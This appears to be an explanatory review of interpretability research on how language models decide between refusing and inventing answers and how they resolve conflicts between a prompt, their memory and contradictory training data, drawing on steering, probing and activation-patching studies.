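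Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

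In the graph for the Michael Batkin question, features related to sport pushed the model to name a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards an apology. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in any chat conversation, so refusal appears to be the default. They also received input from features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

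In the Michael Jordan question, features specific to Jordan activated features for known names and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

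Unexpectedly, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change features far beyond their normal values to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had identified only part of the mechanism.

### When a familiar name leads to an invented answer

In this account, recognising a name switches off the refusal, but a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact being asked for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, it said it could not confidently name one.

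The known-answer features were inactive for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed the known-answer features, the model eventually refused to answer about Karpathy too. The model therefore seems to have answered because the name was familiar, and then picked a plausible title. This explanation of the error is specific, but it again relies on a strong intervention, and here on a single question.

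Models also invent answers more often for some kinds of fact than for others. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models about made-up names, using 15 relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. A relation is linear if roughly the same linear calculation turns the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the correct answer. Lu and colleagues suggest that this calculation also produces an answer for subjects the model has never encountered, whereas non-linear relations have no such calculation. The models invented more answers and refused less often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. However, the study covered only 15 relations, which may differ in other ways that affect refusals.

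### How much an attribution graph covers

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes. They say the examples prove that a mechanism exists, but they don't claim to know how common it is. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. Error nodes have no interpretation, and pruning and grouping remove more detail.

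The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what a feature contributes once attention has moved information to a position, but not why attention moved it there. This is a serious gap for questions about names, because Ferrando and colleagues found that the model's attention to a name changes when the name is unknown.

### Do models use these signals at their normal strength?

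Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether Gemma 2 2B relies on the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had steered. They reproduced the original steering result, but the effect was weaker. On 400 new questions about unknown names, steering raised the rate at which the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

They then set the unknown-name feature to a high value that it also reaches without editing, but only at the end of the name. Refusals changed by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. When they set the feature at the same place to the extreme value that steering produces, refusals rose by 12 points.

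Che and Li also swapped a feature's values between matched questions about known and unknown names to measure how much of the ordinary gap in refusals the feature can explain. They repeated the swap for broader directions, calculated as the difference between the average activations on known and unknown names. In the table, 100% would mean that the swap accounts for the whole gap.

| Signal | Refusals gained by copying the "unknown" value into a known-name question | Refusals lost by copying the "known" value into an unknown-name question |
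|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two single features had any effect clearly different from zero. The broader directions had larger effects. In Llama, inserting the direction was almost enough to produce a normal rate of refusal, but removing it changed little, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information. In Gemma, removing the direction had a large effect, but inserting it did not reproduce most of the gap.

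These results weaken the claim that one feature decides whether Gemma 2 refuses, but they do not show that the feature is irrelevant, because Che and Li edited only one layer at one token. When they made a similarly narrow edit to a separate direction that controls refusals of instructions, refusals fell by 5 points. Removing that direction from every layer and token reduced refusals by 45 points. Ferrando and colleagues had edited the model's weights to remove the unknown-name direction throughout the model, and refusals fell by a large amount.

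Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also found that being able to read the signal did not let them control the behaviour. They gave Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about made-up things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two sets perfectly. However, adding the average difference between the two sets of activations made the model invent more answers instead of fewer. Amplifying an autoencoder feature that was active on 88% of the made-up names and none of the real ones did not change the number of refusals, even at 50 times the feature's normal strength.

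That perfect separation may be partly due to how the names look. The length of a name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. But another detector in the same model could separate obscure real names from common ones, which suggests that the signal partly reflects familiarity.

### Newer models

Google has since replaced Gemma 2, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. Their questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information, so the results concern refusal in general, not unknown names specifically.

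For each question, Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin by taking the highest logit among words that begin an answer and subtracting the highest logit among words that begin a refusal. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question, so the leading answer word was about 26 times as probable as the leading refusal word. The sign of the margin matched the model's full response in 97.6% of cases.

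The margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some information about the problem. But the margin was still positive for 27% of these questions on average, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the margin is a sum of contributions from individual attention heads and layers. Nguyen and colleagues used this to trace which layers the margin comes from. Support for answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model went on to refuse. Most of the support for refusing came later and was often too small to reverse the total. For example, if the early layers contribute +5 and the late ones −2, the total is +3 and the model answers despite a clear internal signal to refuse.

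This differs from the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default and recognition overrides it. The two findings may be compatible, since Haiku also had a pathway that pushed it to name a sport while the refusal pathway was active. The difference may also come from the fine-tuning or the questions. The roles of the components in the newer models are not entirely clear. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components they had classed as promoting answers, this mostly turned refusals into answers, the opposite of what one would expect. They argue that this happens because these components help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

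The separate contributions contain more information than their sum. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict from these contributions whether a question was answerable. It was right 81% of the time and wrongly refused 13% of answerable questions, compared with 69% and 32% when using the sign of the margin.

A model's activations can also contain signs of an error when it does answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. A probe could predict wrong answers and refusals much better from the activations than from the text of the prompt. About 83% of that advantage remained when the refusals were left out, so most of the signal was about whether an attempted answer would be right. In Qwen3, the signal seemed to be only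 about refusal, but that model refused too rarely for a strong test. The probe results do not show that either model uses this information.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents an account in which models handle the limits of their knowledge by refusing to answer by default, and recognizing a name suppresses that refusal. It also cites evidence that models invent answers when the refusal is suppressed by mistake.

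The 2026 experiments support part of that account. Several models contain readable signs that they lack an answer, and strong interventions can change whether they refuse. The evidence that one particular feature controls refusal under normal conditions is much weaker.

Even a complete account of the refusal would not supply the missing fact. When Lindsey and colleagues overrode the refusal for Michael Batkin, the model named an arbitrary sport because it had no stored answer. Sometimes the fact is in the weights, but the model fails to retrieve it from the name. Che and Li asked about the same things using common and rare names, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11 percentage points higher with the common names. Copying the whole activation from the common name into the question with the rare name removed almost all of that difference,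 but copying only the known-name feature removed none of it. The information needed to find the answer is therefore elsewhere in the activation, and the feature indicates only that a name is familiar.

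## A prompt that contradicts what the model learned

Suppose a user tells a language model that the grass is purple and then asks what colour the grass is. Unlike the question about Michael Batkin, this one has an answer in the model's weights, because the training data contained many mentions of green grass. The prompt contains a different answer. The model computes scores for "green" and "purple", and an explanation of its answer has to show why one score was higher.

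Whether a model gives the prompt's answer or the one it memorised depends on many things besides the claim. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open-weight models false statements, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about the same fact. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and use of memory. Part of this is because smaller models know less. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a false claim in the prompt, so they had no memorised answer to override when they repeated the prompt's.

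Changes in wording could matter more than model size. For the same model and false claim, rephrasing the question changed how often the model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 80. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the claim and the question, the rate at which Pythia 2.8B followed the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. In one Ministral model, the same kind of filler reduced that rate by 39 points. They conclude that the balance between prompt and memory is not a stable property of a model. "This model trusts its memory" is therefore a poor explanation of why it answered "green", since it might answer "purple" if the question were rephrased.

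### Memory heads and context heads

The first detailed explanations assigned the two answers to separate parts of the network. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, and GPT-J, a larger model of the same era. They asked questions about capital cities and kept only those a model could answer correctly from memory.

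To trace where each answer came from, they blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to particular earlier words, a few layers at a time. The last token first received information from the question. In later layers, it took the false answer from the word that stated it ("purple" in the grass example). It took some of the remembered answer from "grass" in the question and much of it from the same word in the false sentence, so the false sentence also helped the model retrieve the memory it contradicted.

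Jin and colleagues then measured each head's contribution using a form of activation patching. They ran the model on the original prompt and again with the false answer replaced by a meaningless placeholder. In a third run, they used the original prompt but took one head's output from the placeholder run, keeping all the other heads fixed. If "purple" is 40 percentage points more probable than "green" in the original run but only 10 points more probable in the third, the head accounts for 30 points of purple's lead.

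Some heads in the middle and later layers (context heads) mainly supported the prompt's answer, and others (memory heads) supported the remembered one. Across eight models, removing heads that worked against the remembered answer raised its use from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing heads that worked against the prompt's answer raised that answer's use from 50.3% to 88.8%. On this account, a model answers "purple" when its context heads outweigh its memory heads. Jin and colleagues, who named the two kinds of heads, cautioned that removing them could damage other functions they might have.

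Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role can change with the prompt. They compared false claims made in a single sentence with the same claims supported by a coherent, persuasive paragraph. In a Gemma model, they removed heads one at a time and ranked them by how much this raised the probability of the prompt's answer in the single-sentence case. For two of the top four heads, removal lowered that probability when the prompt used the paragraph. Removing one of these heads raised the probability by 13 percentage points with the sentence but lowered it by 17 points with the paragraph.

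Edits that helped separately could also interfere with each other. When the prompt contained a persuasive false paragraph, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 3%. The best single edit raised this to 12% and the best three together to 24%, but the best ten raised it only to 14%. Each head's input comes from a residual stream that the earlier edits have changed, so the head may no longer do what it did when the researchers tested it alone.

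Li and colleagues conclude that influential attention heads carry information from both the model's memory and the prompt, in proportions that depend on the input. They therefore selected heads whose effects were consistent across all types of conflict and ran the model twice. They saved the heads' outputs in the first run and added scaled copies of them in the second, so that earlier edits could not distort the saved values. In most of their tests, this controlled the answer better than removing heads did.

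Some evidence does support separate heads. Jin and colleagues found that their method still worked when they rewrote the false claims as short documents. Removing a whole group of heads may have a reliable overall effect even if some of them change roles. But if heads do change roles, the label "memory head" describes what a head did on the prompts used to find it, and an analyst would need to test it again on the purple-grass prompt. Components other than attention heads are also involved. *MemoReason* (2026) cites earlier work on "entropy neurons", which suppress copying from the prompt. In that work, removing these neurons changed how a model handles conflicts.

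### One direction that controls reliance on the prompt

If the same heads can support either answer, something earlier in the network may determine which one they support. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3.1 8B. They paired prompts that contained the same false claim and question, but one told the model to ignore the context and the other told it to use only the context. They trained the model on 2,048 examples and counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions.

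They then copied the outputs of attention steps from one prompt of a pair into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, but the prompt's answer became probable inside the model only after layer 24. Minder and colleagues infer that the earlier layers encode which source to use and that later layers fetch the answer. This fits Fouilhé and colleagues' logit lens results, in which the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

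Next, Minder and colleagues trained a single direction at layer 16 to switch the answer when they exchanged its value between paired prompts. To use it as a control, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the value themselves. If *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the activation, the edit is

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

The second term removes the activation's original value along *u*, and the third inserts a chosen value *c*. They used *c* = 6 to select the prompt's answer and *c* = −6 to select the remembered one. For the grass question, +6 should give "purple" and −6 should give "green".

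The edited model got both answers right for 83% of pairs, compared with 95% for the unedited model with written instructions. The same direction also worked in the standard chat version of Llama, which got 73% of pairs right without training on this task. Minder and colleagues also found such directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama, models performed better when the two written instructions produced more widely separated values along the direction (correlation 0.908).

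These results are good evidence that changing one number at one layer can often determine which source the model uses, but weaker evidence about ordinary conversations. Minder and colleagues chose the direction because it switched answers, and such a search can find a pathway that the unedited model rarely uses. The correlation suggests that the models use this pathway when they follow explicit instructions. But a user who claims that the grass is purple usually doesn't say which source to prefer, and the experiment does not show what determines the number in that case. The control also worked better when the model could copy its answer from the prompt than when it had to reason from the false claim.

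### How authoritative the claim sounds

Shih and colleagues found that the stated authority of a claim can influence a model without an instruction. Qwen2.5-7B followed false claims about colour 14% of the time when they were described as rumours in the prompt, but 90% of the time when they were described as definite.

Shih and colleagues calculated the authority direction, the difference between the average activations for the two wordings, from 200 prompts with each wording. The claim was true in every prompt. For grass, the prompts would say that it is definitely green, or that there is a rumour that it is green. Since memory and prompt always agree, the difference cannot come from the model choosing "purple" in one group and "green" in the other. The researchers also balanced the colours so that neither wording went with a particular colour.

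Adding a multiple of this direction made the model follow rumours much more often, and subtracting three times the direction from authoritative prompts reduced how often the model followed them from 90% to 6%. Of the 12 possible colours, the one named in the prompt gained the most in 76% of examples, so the effect was not just a preference for certain colours.

Shih and colleagues estimated directions from three ways of expressing authority (source credibility, cited evidence and agreement among sources), and each direction also influenced the answer when the prompt used another of the three. First-person confidence was an exception in Qwen. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" changed the model's normal behaviour by only about 1 percentage point, and the direction estimated from that contrast had little effect.

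### Exchanging authority values

To test whether the unedited model relies on this direction, Shih and colleagues also exchanged the values that occur naturally. Let *h* be the activation at the end of the rumour prompt and *s* the authority direction, scaled to length 1. The activation's authority value is *z* = *s* · *h*, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. Let *z*<sub>L</sub> be the value for the rumour and *z*<sub>H</sub> the value for the authoritative claim. The exchange gives the rumour prompt the higher value:

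*h*′ = *h* + (*z*<sub>H</sub> − *z*<sub>L</sub>)*s*

For example, suppose activations have only two entries, *s* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (1, 0). The rumour's authority value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. If the authoritative prompt has a value of 2.6, the difference is 2, and the new activation is

*h*′ = (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6)

Its authority value is 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.6, as intended. The edit doesn't change the rest of the activation. The value along (0.8, −0.6), the direction at right angles to *s*, is 0.8 before and after.

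Shih and colleagues also made the reverse exchange, giving the authoritative prompt the rumour's value. They edited eight layers in the same run because changing a single layer had a smaller effect. To calculate what they call gap closure, they added the rise in how often the model followed the claim in rumour prompts to the fall in how often it did so in authoritative prompts, then divided the sum by the original difference between the two rates.

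The maximum on this measure is 200%, because it adds the changes in both rates. With rates of 14% and 90%, the original difference is 76 percentage points. A complete effect would raise the first rate by 76 points and lower the second by 76, a total of 152 points. A gap closure of 68% therefore means that the average exchange achieved about a third of a complete effect.

| Model | Gap closure | 95% confidence interval | Average share of a complete effect |
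|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61–75% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 48–64% | 28% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 30% | 25–37% | 15% |

In OLMo, the exchange leaves about 85% of authority's effect unexplained, rather than the 70% that the gap closure alone might suggest.

Shih and colleagues compared these results with random exchanges and with stricter controls, directions that matched the natural variation in the activations. In Qwen, the authority direction was about seven times as effective as the best of these stricter controls. In Llama and OLMo, it was 2.9 and 2.2 times as effective as the best control of one type. Compared with another type, it was only 1.2 times as effective in Llama and marginally more effective in OLMo. The case for a specific authority signal is therefore much stronger in Qwen than in the other two models.

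### More complete control, but a less certain meaning

A single direction per layer may explain only a third of the effect because authority occupies several directions. Shih and colleagues tested this in Qwen by adding as many as three more directions at each layer, derived from prompts where the claim conflicted with memory. On 24 subjects they had not used to find any of the directions, an exchange produced an average of 33% of the full effect with one direction, 69% with two, 76% with three and 84% with four.

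These figures are weak evidence that a few directions contain most of the authority signal, because the extra directions may not represent authority. Shih and colleagues tested this by shuffling the labels "high authority" and "low authority" among their examples and deriving new directions 99 times. If the extra directions represented authority, the shuffled versions should have done worse. Instead, they did at least as well as the original in all 99 trials with two directions and in 66 with four.

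The extra directions affect whether the model answers "purple" or "green", even for new subjects, and the 84% result shows that they give an analyst a fairly complete way to control the answer. But the test gives no reason to call them authority directions, since sets derived from meaningless labels worked just as well. They might represent something more general about the competition between the two answers.

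### From grass to other questions

Shih and colleagues tested whether a direction found with colour questions also works for other facts, as it should if Qwen has one general representation of authority. They swapped the authority values between pairs of prompts about what objects are made of, using a direction found with either material or colour questions. The material direction closed 57% of the gap, but the colour direction closed only 9%, compared with 4% for the best control direction.

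Transfer was also limited the other way. On the colour questions, directions from the material questions closed 21% of the gap, while directions from the colour questions closed 74% in this comparison. The prompts used to estimate the directions also differed between the two tasks, so the subject of the questions may not be the only reason for the difference.

The values themselves transferred well. Shih and colleagues kept the material direction and inserted authority values from colour prompts. After they adjusted the scale, this closed 68% of the gap, compared with 8% when they broke the link between each value and its authority level. The average high or low value worked about as well as the values from individual prompts, so the useful information seems to be little more than whether the claim sounded authoritative. Each task still needed its own direction for inserting that information.

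An explanation of the grass answer therefore may not apply to other topics. A team that found the authority direction using colour questions could not assume that it also controlled answers about materials, even in the same model.

### Easy to read but hard to change

The difference between reading and influence was sharper for questions about states and countries. Shih and colleagues estimated an authority direction on one of the two subjects and used it to separate high-authority from low-authority prompts about the other. They measured the separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-authority prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-authority one. The AUROC was between 0.995 and 1, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

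The authoritative wording also made the unedited model follow the false claim more often, by 45 percentage points for countries and 49 points for states. But exchanging values along the borrowed direction had little effect at any of the model's 28 layers, at most 0.038 on a scale where 1 would be a complete effect.

The borrowed direction was almost perfectly readable, but it was not a useful way to change the answer. This does not show that the model ignores authority, since the wording clearly changed its answers. The edits covered only one layer at a time, and single-layer edits had been weaker on the colour questions too. The model may use directions specific to each task or spread the signal over several layers.

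Shih and colleagues found further evidence by adding redundant statements to the prompt, for example that each possible answer should be output unchanged. These additions didn't change the facts or the correct answers, but they reduced the influence of authority from 45 to 12 points for countries and from 49 to 7 points for states. About 90% of the encoding of authority remained in the activations. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. A probe would therefore have detected a strong authority signal with or without the added statements, although the signal had far less influence on the answer when they were present.

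### Correcting errors in medical triage

A gap between the information readable inside a model and the model's behaviour matters more when the answer affects a patient. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could use information inside a model to correct its answers. They gave two language models 400 short patient cases; doctors had classified 144 as hazardous and 256 as benign. The prompts did not contradict the models' memory.

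Qwen2.5-7B identified 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The other model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through 33,732 medical concepts that people can read and edit. It identified 51 of the hazards.

Basu and colleagues tried four ways to correct the missed cases. In Steerling, they changed the concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and set 20 hazard-related features to the levels typical of correctly identified cases. They also added the average difference between activations for identified and missed hazards, in separate experiments at layers 22 and 23. The table shows their best results for each method, along with the effects of setting hazard concepts and random concepts to zero. The Steerling figures cover only cases that a doctor wrote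 for the study.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Identified hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to high values from identified cases, Steerling | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Setting hazard concepts to zero, Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting random concepts to zero, Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting autoencoder features, Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding the difference at layer 22, Qwen | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
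| Adding the difference at layer 23, Qwen | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Editing the relevant concepts in Steerling was no better than editing random ones. The autoencoder had 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 changed no classifications. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. The autoencoder may also have been poor, since they trained it on only 400 cases and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is far from sparse.

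The last two interventions are nearly the same edit at neighbouring layers, and both worked only at high strength. At normal strength, the edit at layer 23 corrected five cases and lost five, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. The highest strength gave the best result, but Basu and colleagues did not complete a random control at that strength. At half that strength, the random direction corrected three cases and lost nine, so general disturbance probably does not fully explain the improvement. Even so, 60 of the 79 missed hazards remained uncorrected.

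Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's internal knowledge and its output. That figure is misleading because they subtracted the share of hazards Qwen identified, 45%, from an AUROC of 98%, which measures how well a probe ranks cases and is not a share of hazards. The 45% is also probably too low, because a program classified Qwen's answers by searching for keywords. An improved version of the program raised the share to 73%.

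The probe's score may be too high as a measure of medical knowledge. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only whether a doctor had written the case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did considerably better, but part of its success could come from differences in writing style.

Most of the corrections failed, which is stronger evidence than the size of the gap. Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a human. The language model would not need to use the information, but the alarm would first have to work on hazardous and benign cases from the same source.

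### Conflicts in computer code

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, also studied programming, where an answer can take many lines rather than the one word needed for questions about grass and capital cities. They asked Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write Python programs, then repeated each task with a claim that one of the functions the model had used no longer existed, sometimes naming a replacement. The model followed its memory if it still used the old function and the prompt if it avoided it.

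On capital cities, the larger models relied more on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues later found the same pattern across more models. The 1B model repeated the false capital in 48% of cases, the 3B model in 8% and the 8B model in less than 1%. For Olympic medal winners, which the models had probably learned less well, the figures were 100%, 95% and 77%. In programming, all three models mostly kept using the old functions, but the larger ones followed the prompt more often than the smallest. A larger model may both recall Python better and follow instructions about it better.

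Bae and colleagues report that the models tended to rely more on memory when the prompt attributed the false claim to an authority. For example, attributing a false capital to an announcement by the country's president reduced the 1B model's use of it from 48% to 17%. This comparison differs from the one between "definitely" and "rumour", but it shows that a more official source does not always make a model more likely to accept a claim.

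Bae and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would use the prompt or its memory. The probes worked when they were trained and tested on the same type of task. When they were trained on factual questions and tested on code, accuracy was close to 50% in most layers, no better than guessing, but it peaked at 80.65% in layers 18 to 21 of the larger model (8B). This suggests that the larger model has some shared representation of this choice across tasks, though the peak is the best result from many layers and overstates how well the probes usually transferred.

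The shared signal gave little control over the programs. Bae and colleagues used the probes from the factual questions to try to switch the 8B model's code from following memory to following the prompt, or the reverse, and succeeded in 12.6% of cases. With probes trained on code, overall success rates ranged from 8% to 20%, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

A longer answer can also combine what the model learned with what the prompt says, which a choice between "green" and "purple" does not allow. When the prompt named a replacement function, the 8B model was significantly more likely than the smaller models to include both the old function and the new one. A direction that runs from memory to prompt does not explain such a program well, because the model used both sources.

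## Training data that contradict themselves

A contradiction between training documents may not be visible in a user's question. If one web page says that a woman studied at university A and another says she studied at university B, a language model can learn both claims, but nothing in the question "Where did she study?" shows that its training data disagreed. By contrast, when a user writes that the grass is purple, an analyst can point to the word in the prompt that causes the conflict.

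Training does not prevent this. A model learns by predicting the next word of each document, and its penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose half the documents name university A and half name B. If the model gives A a probability of *p* and B the remainder, its average loss is

−½ ln *p* − ½ ln(1 − *p*)

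The loss is lowest when *p* is 0.5, at 0.69. A model that gave A a 99% probability would have an average loss of 2.31. Training therefore favours keeping both answers, in proportion to how often the documents give them, and no step checks whether both can be true.

The model may also link each answer to a style of writing, such as A to formal biographies and B to forum posts. A single question would then reveal only one answer. Pham and colleagues describe the typical symptom as different answers to the same question asked in different forms. But inconsistent answers do not prove that the training data conflicted, because random word sampling and failed edits to a model's stored facts can also cause them.

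Conflicts in training data are harder to study than conflicts in a prompt. Jin and colleagues could swap the false answer in a prompt for a placeholder, but when the conflict is in the training data, the prompt has no such word to replace. Analysts also rarely know which facts conflict in a model's memory, or which two answers to look for.

### Two biographies for one person

Pham and colleagues solved this problem by creating the conflicts themselves. They invented 2,000 people and wrote each a short biography, using random strings of letters to name the birthplace, university and employer. They discarded any name that appeared in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that represents GPT-2's training data. They then gave 1,000 of the people a second biography with a different university or employer and left the other 1,000 with only one.

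One invented person, Niels Cavalli, studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and finance at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The test prompt repeats the text the biographies share and stops after "University of". The model's next token, "Uk" or "Oh", shows which biography it is following.

Pham and colleagues continued training four open-weight models (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B) on all 3,000 biographies. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same 2,000 people without the contradictory biographies. Each conflicted model therefore had a matching clean model that had learned only "Uk" for Cavalli.

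They call the clean model's answer the ground truth, but neither university exists, and nothing in the text marked either biography as the correct one. The conflicted models gave the other answer for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people, about what choosing at random would produce.

Despite this even split, a model could still strongly favour one answer for each person. For example, if it gives "Uk" a probability of 90% for one person and the equivalent answer 10% for another, its average preference is zero. Pham and colleagues therefore measured the gap between the two answers both with and without regard to which one the model favoured.

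They then used the logit lens to compare the conflicted and clean models layer by layer. In GPT-2 XL, the two models' next-token predictions were similarly uncertain until about layer 40 of 48, then diverged. The other three models showed a similar overall pattern. Attention steps affected the probabilities of the two answers more than did the steps that transform each position separately.

The disagreement becomes visible as competing words at layer 40, but this split does not show where the model stores the two facts, because the logit lens reads only the last position in the prompt. Both universities could already be present in the activations at Cavalli's name, in a form that does not yet resemble either word, before a later attention step moves that information to the last position.

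### Copying activations from the clean model

Activation patching needs a second run in which the answer is clear. For ordinary patching, Pham and colleagues took an activation from a run about another person, who had only one biography and had attended the University of Ukopnwm. They copied it into the run about Cavalli and checked whether the answer changed from "Oh" to "Uk". The activation may also contain other information about that person, which makes the result harder to interpret.

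Cross-model patching avoids this by using the same prompt in both models. The analyst runs the Cavalli prompt through the clean model, saves the output of one component, and inserts it at the same place in the conflicted model. The two models started from the same weights and learned about the same people, so differences between their activations should come mainly from the contradictory biographies.

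The conflicted model was also trained on 1,000 more biographies, so the results could have come from some universities appearing more often in its data. To rule this out, Pham and colleagues trained another clean model on data that assigned the contradictory facts to new people. Every university and employer then appeared as often as in the conflicted data, but no person had two of either. They checked only GPT-2 XL and Qwen, and the results were nearly the same for both.

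The table shows how often cross-model patching changed the conflicted model's answer to the clean model's answer. It includes only cases where the conflicted model initially gave the other answer. The single-layer figures are for the layer that worked best. For the other columns, Pham and colleagues patched 30 attention heads, choosing the heads that contributed most to the unwanted answer in each case.

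| Model | One layer, invented people | One layer, real subjects | 30 heads, invented people | 30 heads, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 14% | 68% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 43% | 81% | 53% |
| OPT 2.7B | 67% | 30% | 98% | 61% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59% | 27% | 92% | 35% |

The best layers to patch were all near the end of the network. Patching them can change the answer, but this is weaker evidence that the models normally settle the conflict there. A late attention step writes almost directly to the output, so copying it from the clean model may just insert the word "Uk" after the conflicted model has retrieved both answers.

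Ordinary patching of a single layer worked slightly better than cross-model patching on the invented people, with success rates from about 24% to 73%. Ordinary patching also did better when Pham and colleagues patched 30 heads. The main advantage of cross-model patching is that it doesn't require another person with the right answer and no conflict, which is hard to find among real people.

GPT-2 XL's low scores are partly due to its larger number of attention heads. It has 1,200 and Llama 3.2 1B has 512, so 30 heads are a much smaller share of the total in GPT-2 XL. In both models, the success rate rose quickly until Pham and colleagues had patched about 5% of the heads (roughly 60 in GPT-2 XL and 26 in Llama), then levelled off. Randomly chosen heads consistently did worse on the real subjects, so the selected heads have a particular role.

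### Why real subjects are harder

The real subjects came from DynamicQA, an existing set of questions. The contradictions about them were still artificial, because Pham and colleagues created these through training too, by adding counterfactual versions of the facts.

Single-layer patching was less successful on these subjects in all four models, by 7 to 36 percentage points, probably because the models had already encountered the subjects and answers in their original training data. A random string such as "Ukopnwm" has no earlier associations, but the name of a real city may appear in thousands of documents about other things. The "clean" model has learned from those documents too, so "clean" means only that it was not trained on the added conflict.

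Pham and colleagues also listed the 30 attention heads that contributed most to each answer and excluded those that contributed strongly to both. This left an average of 7 to 14 heads per case for the invented people and fewer, 5 to 11, for the real subjects. Most of the influential heads therefore supported both answers, as Li, Chen and Tong had found for conflicts between prompt and memory.

Ablation worked better on the invented people when it left these shared heads intact. In OPT, setting all 30 selected heads to zero produced the desired answer in 48% of cases, compared with 99% when only the specialised heads were set to zero, plausibly because deleting a shared head also removes support for the desired answer. Cross-model patching usually worked less well when it left out the shared heads, perhaps because the clean model's signal passes through them too.

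Pham and colleagues also used the two-run method of Li, Chen and Tong to amplify the heads that supported the desired answer. Amplifying 30 heads produced that answer in 84% to 99% of cases for the invented people and 48% to 78% for the real subjects. Amplifying only the specialised heads raised the lowest success rate for the invented people to 97%. This gives considerable control over the answer, but the analyst must know the right answer before choosing the heads.

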